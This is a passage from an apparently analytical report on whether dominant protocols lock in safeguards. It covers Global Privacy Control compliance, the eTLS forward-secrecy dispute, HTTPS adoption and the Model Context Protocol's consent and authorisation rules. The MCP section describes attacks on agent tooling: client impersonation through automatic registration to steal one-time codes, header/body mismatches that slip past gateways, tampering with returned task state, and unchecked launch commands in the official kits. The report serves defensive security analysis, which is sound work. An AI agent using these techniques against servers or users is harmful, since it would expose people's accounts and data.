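DNT was a signal, and it protected hardly anyone even though every major browser included it. The episode also shows that the developers of a dominant framework can weaken a signal by using their greatest power, which is to set the default for everyone. As more systems send a request automatically, honouring it costs recipients more, and they can more easily say that nobody really meant it.

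### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is DNT's successor and works in nearly the same way, but is backed by law. The browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request. A company covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act must stop selling or sharing the user's personal information when it receives this line. It may still pass data to a "service provider" whose contract forbids using the data for the provider's own purposes. California's 2022 settlement with the cosmetics chain Sephora established that ignoring GPC breaks the law, according to *SoK: Advances and Open Problems in Web Tracking* (2025). *Technical Report* (2025) lists California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey as states that legally required companies to respect GPC in November 2025. The *SoK* survey also names Montana, Oregon and Texas among states that recognise universal opt-outs.

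Giving the browser's opt-out request legal force has not produced full compliance. The request often passes through several parties, any of which can drop it. The website records the opt-out in a short code called a privacy string, often using specialist consent software, and advertisers on the page are supposed to read the string and comply.

Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the first hand-off in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* by sending GPC requests to 11,708 websites three times between December 2023 and April 2024. About a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data had at least one of the four kinds of privacy string the researchers could check, and 43 to 45 percent of those sites recorded the opt-out in every string they had. So about 15 percent of all the sites that appeared to sell or share data visibly passed the test,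 while the rest either failed it or had no string to check.

The later steps look worse. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular websites from Californian internet addresses between August and November 2025. They first visited without opting out, then tried GPC, then the buttons in consent banners, and finally privacy strings they inserted themselves. In their data, 82.7 percent of advertisers never received a privacy string in either of the industry's two main formats. An advertiser could still have read the GPC line directly, since the browser attaches it to every request. But every method of opting out reduced the loading of advertising material, including invisible tracking images, at most slightly. Aziz and Wilson counted only known advertisers, so the exception for service providers can't easily explain this.

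They also cite an earlier study in which advertisers' bids to show an ad to Californians who had opted out were, in most cases, statistically indistinguishable from their bids for those who hadn't. If advertisers had stopped using the data of people who opted out, the bids should probably have changed.

The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026) describes an audit by the privacy firm webXray that covered more than 7,000 sites and named particular companies. The audit's results appear below with the others.

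| Source | When | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study cited by Hausladen and colleagues | August 2022 | Sites that respected GPC | 12% |
| Hausladen and colleagues | April 2024 | Data-selling sites with a privacy string that recorded the opt-out in every string | 45% |
| Aziz and Wilson | Late 2025 | Advertisers that never received a string | 82.7% |
| webXray, in The Markup | Published April 2026 | Cases in which tracking continued despite GPC | Google 86%, Meta 69%, Microsoft 50% |

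The companies dispute webXray's figures. Microsoft told The Markup that it honours GPC for personalised advertising but needs certain cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, to operate its services. Google said the audit misunderstood its products. They have a point, since a cookie alone doesn't prove that anyone sold or shared data. But webXray found that Meta's tracking code didn't check for the GPC signal at all, which is hard to explain as a difference of interpretation. Meta did not immediately reply to The Markup's questions.

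The rise from 12 to 45 percent suggests that legal backing helped, though the two studies used different samples and tests. Hausladen and colleagues blame DNT's failure on the lack of legal backing, since California law required companies only to disclose whether they honoured it. A company that ignores a GPC request risks a penalty, so the retention condition could now be met if penalties are likely enough. California's privacy agency has fined companies millions of dollars, but webXray estimates that fining every violator it found could bring in billions, so a company may reasonably bet that it won't be fined.

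Hausladen and colleagues recommend that regulators begin with the biggest publishers, which tend to use the same privacy strings on all their sites, so one correction can fix many sites. The lock-in proposal relies on this kind of benefit from concentration, but here it comes only after a regulator has made the large company act.

GPC has legal force, unlike DNT, which companies could freely ignore, but it is harder to send. DNT was in every major browser, while Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that Chrome and Safari don't yet have a built-in GPC setting, so their users need an extension to send it.

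### Forward secrecy and Enterprise Transport Security

If a connection has forward secrecy, someone who records its encrypted traffic today and steals the server's long-term private key next year still can't read the recording.

The usual method is for the two sides to create a temporary key for each connection and then throw it away. In its original form, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, this works with two public numbers, g and p. The browser picks a secret random number a and sends A = gᵃ mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. The server picks its own secret number b and sends B = gᵇ mod p. Each side can then calculate the same key:

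K = Bᵃ mod p = Aᵇ mod p.

An eavesdropper sees A and B but can't feasibly work out a, b or K when the numbers are large enough. Once both sides have deleted their secrets, nobody can recover the key.

In earlier versions of TLS this protection was optional. TLS 1.3, which the IETF completed in 2018, removed the key exchange methods that lacked it. The change benefited users but caused problems for organisations, mostly banks, that had been inspecting their own encrypted traffic. They sent a copy of all their traffic to monitoring equipment, which used the servers' private keys to decrypt it and search for malware, stolen data or the cause of a fault. Because TLS 1.3 uses a new secret for each connection, the equipment could no longer decrypt all the traffic with one stored key.

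BITS, a financial industry group, asked for a way around this. Some participants at the IETF proposed a small change in which the server would use the same b for every connection and give the monitoring equipment a copy. The equipment, or anyone who stole b, could then take A from any recorded connection and calculate Aᵇ. If a server handled a million connections a day and kept the same b for 30 days, one theft would expose up to 30 million recorded connections.

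According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the IETF decided against standardising the idea, and BITS took it to ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI published it in October 2018 as Enterprise TLS, or eTLS.

ETSI (2018) presented the industry's case that data centre operators have to find faults, detect attacks and show that they comply with regulations, and that some of this requires decrypting traffic after the event. The need generally arises where one organisation controls both ends of the connection, so it is not intercepting other people's traffic. ETSI also argued that without such a variant, operators might return to older, less secure protocols. This is a serious argument, because a bank that stayed on an old version of TLS without forward secrecy would not improve its customers' privacy either.

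EFF replied that operators who control the servers can keep logs there and leave out passwords and other sensitive details, which they can't do when they copy all the traffic. It also warned that the variant might end up outside data centres. Someone could install it on a public website, deliberately or by accident, and visitors would probably never know.

They wouldn't know because the server still sends a number B that looks like any other. From a single connection, a browser can't determine whether the server chose b a moment ago or last month, or whether it will delete b afterwards. A repeated B might suggest reuse, but the browser could detect it only if it kept a record and reconnected before the server changed its key. ETSI's design puts a notice in the server's certificate, but this helps only if the user's software checks for it. The IETF's security directors agreed that standard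 TLS 1.3 software could connect to such a server without modification.

The directors objected most to the name. In a formal statement, the IETF (2018) told ETSI that a protocol with "TLS" in its name would mislead developers and users into thinking that it had the properties of TLS. ETSI had written in 2017 that it had no plans to use the name. The directors argued that reusing one secret number was enough to violate the assumptions behind TLS 1.3 and make this "a qualitatively different protocol". ETSI gave way and renamed the protocol Enterprise Transport Security, or ETS.

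The IETF could therefore force the protocol to change its name, but could not block the protocol itself. TLS 1.3 kept forward secrecy, and buyers who ask for TLS 1.3 by name can still insist on the genuine protocol. Ordinary website visitors benefit less because they rarely choose a protocol by name.

Neither ETSI's announcement nor its critics gave figures for how many organisations adopted the variant. An outside survey would miss most of them, since the intended servers sit inside private networks. The case is therefore good evidence that a determined industry can obtain a compatible version without the safeguard, but it doesn't show whether such a version spreads widely.

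In TLS 1.3, forward secrecy is partly a mutually enforced feature. A browser and a server can't set up a TLS 1.3 connection with the old key exchange methods, though a browser that also supports TLS 1.2 can fall back to that version, where forward secrecy is optional. Even in TLS 1.3, the step that protects users, deleting the secret number, is a local feature, because it happens inside the server, where nobody else can see it. The same split could easily arise in AI. A protocol might require every agent to present a certificate promising that it deletes personal data after each task. Other agents could refuse to connect without the certificate, but they couldn't check the deletion.

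Gillmor (2018), in *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman*, tried to extend enforcement to the hidden part by proposing that browsers and other clients avoid servers that appeared to reuse their secrets. The draft expired in June 2019 and never became a standard. If a bank had used ETS on its public website, a browser that followed the proposal would have blocked its users from their accounts, while a rival that ignored it would have let them in.

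## Measured adoption of security on the internet

A browser that blocks insecure websites risks losing its users to one that doesn't. Even so, browsers helped move nearly the whole web to encrypted connections, mostly between 2015 and 2020. The technology had been ready since 2000, so something other than the technology must have caused the delay.

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, has no encryption. Anyone who controls part of the route, such as the owner of a café's wifi, can read a page or change it on the way. HTTPS sends the same messages through TLS, which encrypts them. The website also presents a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that the site's encryption key belongs to its domain name. The browser checks the certificate automatically.

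### Why websites left HTTPS off

Netscape, an early browser maker, introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, and the IETF published a standard for it in 2000. For years, sites used it mostly for payments. In *The overengineering and non-deployment of SSL/TLS* (2009), the internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton complained that many sites used HTTPS for the login page and then sent people back to HTTP. That protected the password, but anyone on the same wireless network could read everything that followed.

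Templeton gave several reasons why sites stayed with HTTP. Small sites were reluctant to buy and renew certificates. HTTPS needed extra messages back and forth before a page could load, which slowed visits to distant servers. Browsers also warned about pages that mixed secure and insecure parts so often that people began to ignore the warnings. A link had to specify either HTTP or HTTPS and could not ask for HTTPS with HTTP as a fallback, so people writing links chose HTTP because it always worked. Sites that stayed with HTTP avoided these problems, and their visitors bore most of the risk.

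*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) found that about half of the most popular sites still used HTTP by default in February 2017. A site uses HTTPS by default if it redirects visitors who arrive over HTTP. Many sites that didn't redirect visitors offered HTTPS only to those who asked for it. The table adds figures for August 2017 from *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) and Chrome's figures from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

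| Date | Measure | HTTPS share |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Page loads in Chrome | 30–45% |
| February 2016 | 100 leading sites, by default | 24% |
| April 2016 | About a million popular sites, by default | 5% |
| February 2017 | 100 leading sites, by default | 44% |
| February 2017 | About a million popular sites, by default | 10% |
| August 2017 | Top 10,000 sites, available | 60% |
| August 2017 | Rest of the top million, available | 45% |
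| About 2020 | Page loads in Chrome | 95–99% |

The measures aren't interchangeable. Page loads give most weight to a few very large sites and depend on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who each open the same nine insecure pages from a Google search. One opens each result in a new tab, and 10 percent of that person's page loads use HTTPS. The other presses the "Back" button after each result, which reloads Google's secure page, so the share is 50 percent. But every measure rose, and the increase in Chrome is far too large for browsing habits to explain.

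### Free certificates, a mandate and warnings

Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread: free and easy certificates, a US government mandate, and browser warnings.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019), several of whom founded it, describe the system in *Let's Encrypt*. Just before Let's Encrypt opened, the five largest paid authorities charged an average of $178 a year to cover one domain. Administrators often needed over an hour to install a certificate, and they let about a fifth of certificates lapse before renewing them.

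Let's Encrypt issues certificates automatically and for free. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a challenge, such as placing a particular file at a particular address on the site, which only someone who controls the site can do. The program then collects the certificate and can install and renew it. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to push administrators to automate renewal. Templeton had proposed nearly the same procedure in 2009. By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates, and about 200 web hosting companies had built it into their services.

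The US mandate required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. 18F (2017), a government technology office, reported that the share of the executive branch's .gov domains supporting HTTPS had grown from a clear minority to a clear majority, overtaking the private sector. The mandate worked much better than the government's 1988 requirement to buy OSI equipment, probably in part because anyone with a browser could check whether an agency had complied. It applied only to federal sites, though, so its direct effect on the rest of the web was small.

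In early 2017 Firefox and Chrome started to warn people about HTTP pages, at first only when they were about to type in a password or card number. Browser makers also reserved some new features for HTTPS sites, and Google's search engine ranked those sites very slightly higher.

### Which change mattered most

Adoption was already growing before any of the three changes. Felt and colleagues cite a study that found a 23 percent rise in the number of top-million sites with certificates between 2012 and 2013. The share of leading sites with HTTPS by default then nearly doubled in the year to February 2017, when the new warnings had barely started. Site owners may have been preparing for the warnings, but Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among leading sites to public demand and the features reserved for HTTPS. For smaller sites, they credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such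 as Squarespace.

Let's Encrypt's own figures fit that division. In January 2019, about 35 percent of the top million sites with HTTPS used its certificates, but those certificates protected only 3.6 percent of the secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Among 94,000 consistently popular sites that used Let's Encrypt, 75 percent had previously used HTTPS with a certificate from another authority. The share of encrypted page loads rose from about 39.5 percent in December 2015 to 46 percent in August 2016, though eWeek notes that Let's Encrypt was not responsible for the whole gain. Let's Encrypt probably increased the number of secure sites much more than the share of secure page loads.

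Mirian and colleagues compared possible influences on HTTPS adoption across the top million sites. A site's age and server software barely predicted whether it had HTTPS. Many new sites lacked it, so the problem wouldn't have disappeared as old sites closed. Price and hosting company were better predictors. The table shows sites outside the top 10,000 in August 2017, with the terms the researchers found when they signed up as customers a few months later.

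| Host | How a customer got HTTPS | Sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Free and automatic | 81% |
| Digital Ocean | Customer set it up | 51% |
| OVH | Free and automatic for new sites | 49% |
| Self-hosted | Owner set it up | 25% |
| GoDaddy | Extra charge on most services | 24% |

Cloudflare's result suggests that automatic setup helps a great deal. But OVH, which also had automatic setup, did no better than Digital Ocean, where customers had to set up HTTPS themselves. Many of OVH's sites may have predated its automatic setup. Customers who chose Cloudflare may also have cared more about security to begin with. Because the study is correlational, it can't show how many sites would have adopted HTTPS without free certificates.

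The same researchers found that sites rarely gave up HTTPS. Between August and December 2017, only 0.08 percent of the less popular sites failed to renew an expired certificate, although most renewed late. In the terms used earlier, feature retention was nearly complete among sites that had adopted HTTPS.

Free certificates and browser warnings probably strengthened each other. Suppose a small site earns $2,000 a year from its visitors, and HTTPS costs $178 for the certificate and $100 in labour. A warning that drives away 10 percent of visitors costs the site $200, which is less than the $278 for HTTPS, so the owner saves money by ignoring the warning. If the certificate is free and the labour costs $10, a warning that drives away 1 percent of visitors makes HTTPS worthwhile. In the retention condition, Let's Encrypt lowered c, the feature's cost, and browsers raised λ, the share of the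 network's value that a holdout loses.

### How Chrome tightened the rules

Chrome became strict only after most of the web had switched to HTTPS. In 2015, a warning on every HTTP page would have interrupted more than half of all page loads. Thompson and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security, say that today's high adoption makes stronger measures possible. This supports the earlier point that refusing to connect is less disruptive when there are fewer holdouts.

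Without stronger measures, the share of page loads over HTTPS hardly moved between 2020 and 2025. Much of the remaining HTTP traffic went to private addresses, such as those of home routers and company intranets. An address such as 192.168.0.1 belongs to a different device on each network, so no certificate authority can confirm who owns it. On public sites alone, HTTPS had reached about 97 percent of page loads on Linux and over 99 percent on Android and Mac. Some of the companies responsible for the rest could have switched fairly easily but had never given it attention.

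The last few percent of page loads without HTTPS matter because an attacker needs only one of them to send someone to a malicious page, which makes this close to a weakest-link harm. If someone loads 1,000 public pages a week and 99 percent use HTTPS, the attacker still has ten chances that week.

In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an insecure public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). To keep the warnings tolerable, Chrome doesn't repeat them for sites a person visits regularly. In an earlier trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. People can still continue to the site or turn the warnings off, so the change puts pressure on insecure websites without blocking them.

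Chrome can now set deadlines for the whole web. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, says Chrome intends to stop trusting one type of certificate authority key on 15 March 2027, as part of a move toward encryption that can withstand quantum computers. This gives sites just over three months to replace certificates that depend on such a key. After that, Chrome will show users a full-page warning instead of any site still using one of those certificates.

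### DNSSEC, RPKI and IPv6

Three other upgrades have spread more slowly, and none has had an enforcer like Chrome. The adoption figures come from Bucknall and colleagues, who checked them in October 2026. The figures measure different things, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Upgrade | Adoption | Who pays | Who benefits | Can anyone refuse non-adopters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
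| HTTPS | 95–99% of page loads in Chrome | Websites | Visitors, and sites that need their trust | Yes, browsers |
| RPKI | About half of internet routes | Networks | Networks whose traffic others might divert | Not yet, without losing about half the internet |
| IPv6 | About half of users | Networks and websites, which must run two systems | Mainly networks short of addresses | Not without losing about half of users |
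| DNSSEC | Under 10% of domains | Domain owners | People looking up the domain | Not without losing most domains |

Adoption of DNSSEC, which authenticates answers from the internet's address directory, is still below 10% 21 years after its introduction. A domain's owner has to sign the records and keep the signatures valid, and a mistake can make the site unreachable. Most of the benefit goes to visitors, who usually can't tell whether a domain has DNSSEC. The computers that look up addresses for visitors could reject unsigned answers, but those visitors would then lose access to nearly the whole web. HTTPS may also have reduced demand for DNSSEC, because if a forged answer sends someone to an impostor's server, the impostor normally can't present a valid certificate and the browser shows a warning.

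RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) lets networks check who has the right to announce a route to a block of internet addresses. The internet's many separate networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, and originally they had to trust these announcements. With RPKI, the holder of some addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce them. Other networks can then discard an announcement that contradicts the record. The holder gains little if no other network checks the record, and networks that check gain little if few holders have published records.

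*Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) simulated this kind of problem for earlier proposals to secure routes. The simulation started with a few adopters, such as military networks or large internet providers. In each round, every other network adopted the protocol if the immediate security benefit to it exceeded the cost, which increased the benefit for others in the next round. Almost every network adopted the protocol when the cost was below a certain threshold, and almost none did when it was above. Against fairly weak attackers, a protocol that authenticated the whole route could succeed at up to ten times the cost of one that, like RPKI, authenticated only the route's starting point.

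RPKI's actual adoption, at about half, matches neither extreme. One likely reason is that the simulation gave every network the same cost, whereas real networks' costs differ. Adoption may also still be rising. Chan and colleagues warned against using their results as direct predictions, but the simulation shows how a modest reduction in cost could greatly increase adoption.

IPv6 isn't mainly a security feature, and the main obstacle to its adoption is the incompatibility with IPv4 described earlier. A website that adopts IPv6 can't save money by dropping IPv4, because about half of users still need IPv4.

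Apart from warnings, HTTPS had an advantage over all three because every major browser had supported it for years. A website that turned it on could protect nearly all its visitors immediately, whatever other websites did. HTTPS therefore avoided most of the starting problem that Ozment and Schechter described. The comparison can't separate this advantage from the effect of enforcement. RPKI has reached half of routes without an enforcer like Chrome, so refusal isn't necessary for substantial adoption.

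### How far the comparison applies to AI

Most likely, a few dominant browsers could impose HTTPS on millions of websites once certificates were cheap and most traffic had already moved. This is encouraging for the lock-in proposal in one respect, because it shows that a few widely used programs can spread a safeguard if they sit between users and everyone else and can detect who lacks it. But HTTP's dominance didn't help. The web's shared standard kept an insecure default in place for about two decades, and companies that controlled a different layer did much to replace it.

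Four upgrades are too few to establish a rule, especially when several causes acted on HTTPS at once. More fundamentally, encryption is easier to check than many AI safeguards. A browser can determine in a fraction of a second whether a certificate is valid, and every browser maker agrees on what counts as valid. People often disagree about whether an AI system's answer is safe, and the same output may offend one group and not another. *Building Trust* observes that a software vulnerability is present from the time someone writes the code, while a safety hazard can emerge years later as social expectations change. Developers also lack an agreed way to report how safe a model is, which makes it hard for anyone to refuse unsafe models.

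Let's Encrypt ran into this difficulty when, for a time, it checked each applicant against Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate. Aas and colleagues explain that it stopped because such lists contain errors, people dispute what counts as safe content, and a certificate authority can only cut off a whole domain, so a news site could lose its certificate over one infected advertisement. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by 2019. Their certificates were valid because a certificate confirms who controls a domain, not whether they are honest. An AI agent with a valid certificate could also be dishonest.

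## Agent protocols in use: the case of MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the nearest thing AI has to a dominant open protocol, and its specification already calls for several safeguards. Its first two years are therefore the closest available test of whether a dominant open framework can lock in safety properties.

### How MCP works

MCP connects three pieces of software. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The client is a component inside the host that handles its connections. The server is a program that gives the AI model access to tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's customer records. Some servers run on the user's computer, where the host starts them. Others are remote, and the client reaches them over the web.

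Suppose someone asks an assistant to clear old files out of an online drive. The client gets a list of tools from the drive's server, and the host gives the model their descriptions. The model picks the delete tool and fills in the file names. The host should then show the user the planned action and wait for approval. Once the user agrees, the client sends the request, and the server deletes the files and reports back. The server can also pause partway to send a question of its own, such as "Delete 3 files?", an example from the preview of the protocol's latest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

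The host is responsible for consent, meaning the user's approval of an action. A remote server is responsible for authorisation, which means checking that a client may use a particular person's account. The main standard for this is OAuth, the system behind the web pages that ask whether one app may access your account with another. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, describe a process that usually goes like this:

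1. The client contacts the server without permission. The server refuses and tells it where to apply.
2. The client registers, or identifies itself in another way, and gives a return address.
3. The user's browser opens a page where the user logs in and approves the connection.
4. The authorisation service sends a one-time code to the return address.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token and includes the token in every later request.

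A thief might intercept the code at step 4. To guard against this, the client picks a random secret v and sends only H(v) at step 3, where H is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. At step 5 the client has to present v itself, which the thief can't work out from H(v).

Many servers then repeat the process with another company, for example to read a user's notes in Notion. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment can therefore span several organisations. A mistake by any of them can expose the user's account.

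### How far it has spread

OpenAI began supporting MCP in March 2025, four months after its rival Anthropic released it. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted it, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. That month Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up inside the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

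Growth continued in 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits quadrupled during the year to more than 400 million. Automated systems probably account for many of these downloads, so the number of servers is a better measure of adoption, although estimates of it depend heavily on what people count.

| What was counted | Date | Number |
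|---|---|---|
| Active public servers, according to Anthropic | December 2025 | Over 10,000 |
| Potential servers, in a study cited by Bucknall and colleagues | February 2026 | Over 70,000 |
| Remote servers that answered Zhou and colleagues' test message | Published May 2026 | 7,973 |
| Servers in the directory for Anthropic's Claude | July 2026 | Over 950 |

The internet took about two decades to reach 70,000 hosts, as Bucknall and colleagues note, while MCP took about 15 months to reach a similar number of potential servers. The first step of the lock-in argument has probably come true for connecting agents to tools.

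Agents can also use tools without MCP. According to Zhou and colleagues, Anthropic's own guidance now suggests that agents can often do local work through command-line programs or skills built into the application, and presents MCP as the way to reach remote services. MCP's safeguards don't apply when an agent deletes files from the command line.

### The request for consent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but it acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce" this or its other safety principles at the protocol level. The lower-case "must" also weakens the consent rule, because the specification gives the word its binding technical meaning only when it is in capitals.

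A server can't enforce consent because it receives the same message whether the user approved the action or the host never asked. Consent therefore depends on the host, and asking for it can take a lot of the user's time. If an agent calls 200 tools during a task and each approval takes five seconds, the user spends about 17 minutes approving them. A host that asks less often is more pleasant to use, so competition between hosts probably weakens the consent rule.

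Some confirmation steps are likely to remain because customers want them. Supabase, a database company, plans to have its server ask users for confirmation before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data, according to a statement published by Model Context Protocol (2026).

Servers can also attach notes describing how a tool behaves, but a malicious server can write false ones. Under the specification, hosts are not to trust these notes unless they trust the server, but hosts decide for themselves which servers to trust.

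### Authorisation arrived late

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, and its first version had no authentication requirement for remote servers. Its developers have revised the rules four times since.

| Version | Main change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirement |
| March 2025 | OAuth becomes the framework, but authorisation itself is optional |
| June 2025 | Servers must check that a token was meant for them |
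| November 2025 | A new method for clients to identify themselves, with the old one as a fallback |
| July 2026 | The old method is formally deprecated, and clients must check who issued a code |

Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. The best measurements come from Zhou and colleagues, who searched the internet for MCP servers, found 28,715 candidate addresses and sent each an MCP greeting. Of the 7,973 that replied properly, 40.55 percent let anyone use their tools, 29 percent relied on a fixed key or token, and 30.45 percent used OAuth.

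The 40 percent figure overstates the danger. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Authorisation mostly protects the server's owner and its customers, so an owner with valuable data has a good reason to turn it on. But the customer database was left open by mistake, and an optional safeguard does little to prevent such mistakes.

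The researchers then tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and confirmed at least one flaw in every one. The most common kind, found in 115 of them (96.6 percent), involved dynamic client registration, the original method for completing step 2. This method is attractive because it lets any program register itself automatically. Registering 100 kinds of client by hand with 8,000 servers would take 800,000 registrations.

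Automatic registration also lets an attacker register a program under a familiar name, with a return address the attacker controls. The attacker sends the victim a link to the genuine login page, and if the victim approves, the one-time code goes to the attacker. The secret v does not prevent this, because the attacker started the process and chose it.

The 96.6 percent figure comes only from MCP servers that supported automatic registration, which 46 percent of the OAuth servers advertised, so it may not hold for MCP servers in general. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, and those servers may well have been safer. They did not attack real users' data, so some of the flaws might be hard to exploit fully. Still, they checked all 325 flaws by hand, and their reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

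Bucknall and colleagues explain that server developers often lacked the expertise to set up automatic registration safely. Since November 2025, MCP's preferred method has been for a client to identify itself with a web address where its maker publishes details such as the client's permitted return addresses. An attacker would normally need control of that web address to impersonate the client.

MCP kept the old method, automatic registration, so that existing clients and servers would still work together. This reduces the benefit of the new method, because an attacker can use the old one wherever a server still accepts it. In the July 2026 version, MCP's maintainers promise to remove automatic registration eventually. Their new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so that can't happen before July 2027. Even after the removal, a server will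 go on accepting the old method until its operator updates the server.

Another change in July shows a better way to introduce a safeguard. A single client may deal with many authorisation services, and a malicious one can trick it into handing over a code issued by an honest one. Each service can prevent this by including its name with the code. For now, a client must check any name it receives before using the code, but services don't have to include one. Model Context Protocol warned that clients in a future version will be expected to reject any response without a name. If that happens, the safeguard will be mutually enforced, and services will have had time to prepare.

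Protocols that connect agents to each other may be further behind on security. Carter and Hermansen report that security experts at the Linux Foundation's February 2026 forum described authentication and encryption as almost entirely absent from these protocols.

### A flaw in the official kits

Developers can build on MCP's official software development kits instead of implementing the protocol themselves, but anything built with the kits inherits their weaknesses. In April 2026, the security company OX Security disclosed one such weakness. When a host starts a server on the user's computer, the kits pass a command from the host's settings to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who can influence those settings may be able to run a harmful program.

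One proposed fix was for clients to start only verified servers that each have a manifest, which is a published description of the program. Anthropic declined to change the protocol, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company called the behaviour "expected". According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic's position is that MCP assumes a host's settings are trustworthy, so each host's developer has to protect them. MCP's security policy now states this explicitly.

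Anthropic's position is reasonable for a simple application on a personal computer. The settings exist to tell the host which programs to run, and someone who can edit them can often run programs anyway. The fix would also have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published a manifest.

But in some applications other people's input can reach the settings, and the developers may not realise that they have to check it. If 1,000 applications did this and 95 percent of their developers added a check, 50 would still be exposed, whereas a check in the kits would protect every application that installed the update.

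Bostrom saw this danger in shared code, where everyone who builds on it may inherit the same flaw. If the 1,000 applications had been divided equally among ten unrelated kits, a flaw in one kit would have affected about 100 of them. Dominance also makes some flaws harder to fix, because each new server adds to the number that a breaking change would disrupt, and in this case the weakness remained because of the need for compatibility.

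### The July 2026 revision

Three months later, MCP's maintainers released a version that did break compatibility. Until then, a client and a remote server had usually started by exchanging setup messages, and the server then kept track of the session. The new version makes each request self-contained, so any of a company's machines can answer it. Developers had asked for this because it makes large services easier to run. The four main official software development kits supported the new version the day it came out.

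The maintainers were evidently willing to break compatibility for a change that users wanted. The two cases differ because the kits could do part of the work of moving to self-contained requests, while every local server developer would have had to publish a manifest. But the maintainers also wrote that they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm. If they keep to that, safeguards that require such changes will become harder to add.

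Observers disagree about whether the new version of MCP is safer. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, companies using the old version had no straightforward way to decide whether a given agent could make a given request for a given user. The new version puts the tool's name in a header, a label outside the main message, so a company can send all its agents' traffic through a gateway that blocks forbidden tools.

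Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises similar warnings from Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. For instance, if a request had "search" in its header but "delete" in its main message, the gateway would read the header and let it through. MCP requires servers to reject such mismatches, so the trick works only if the server's developer left out the check.

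Akamai also warns that someone could tamper with unfinished tasks. A server that no longer stores session data may send a task's state to the client, which returns it with the next request. In the "Delete 3 files?" example, the state is a lightly encoded list of the files. If the server doesn't check that the returned list is unchanged, someone could swap in another file after the user has approved the deletion.

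These views are compatible. A large company with a gateway can now enforce its own rules more easily, much as employers could require SSH on their own machines, while a small developer has more checks to get right. The changes may therefore improve security most in organisations that already had security staff.

Anthropic also lets an administrator connect a tool for a whole organisation. Employees then get access through their normal work login. This should reduce mistakes in setting up authorisation, but employees no longer decide whether to connect the tool.

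The July version also began to retire two features related to safety. One, called roots, lets a host tell a server which folders to work in. The other lets servers send log messages to clients. Both will keep working for at least a year, and developers can replace roots with a server's own settings and logging with separate monitoring tools. The maintainers may have good technical reasons, but the change shows that even core features of a dominant protocol can be temporary, and that a safeguard that depends on one may have to move elsewhere.

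### Who can change MCP

Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol specification, but a group of maintainers, currently two lead maintainers and six other core maintainers, decides whether to accept it. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of companies. Under the project's governance rules, the lead maintainers can veto any decision and hold their positions for life. The project calls them "Benevolent Dictators for Life", a half-joking open-source title.

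Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. Each change then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from a Linux Foundation company. The lead maintainers can also appoint and remove core maintainers, which weakens this check on them.

The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls the budget and reviews proposals to add projects, but it doesn't write MCP's specification. When Anthropic donated MCP to the foundation, it said the protocol's governance model would "remain unchanged".

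The Agentic AI Foundation has eight platinum (top-tier) members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has a seat on the board and another on the technical committee. The charter allows no more than eight platinum members, and the foundation lists the $350,000 membership as unavailable.

Members in the next tier, gold, share one board seat. The foundation started with 18 gold members. In February it announced 18 more, including JPMorgan Chase and the Chinese company Huawei (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The lower tiers have no board seats.

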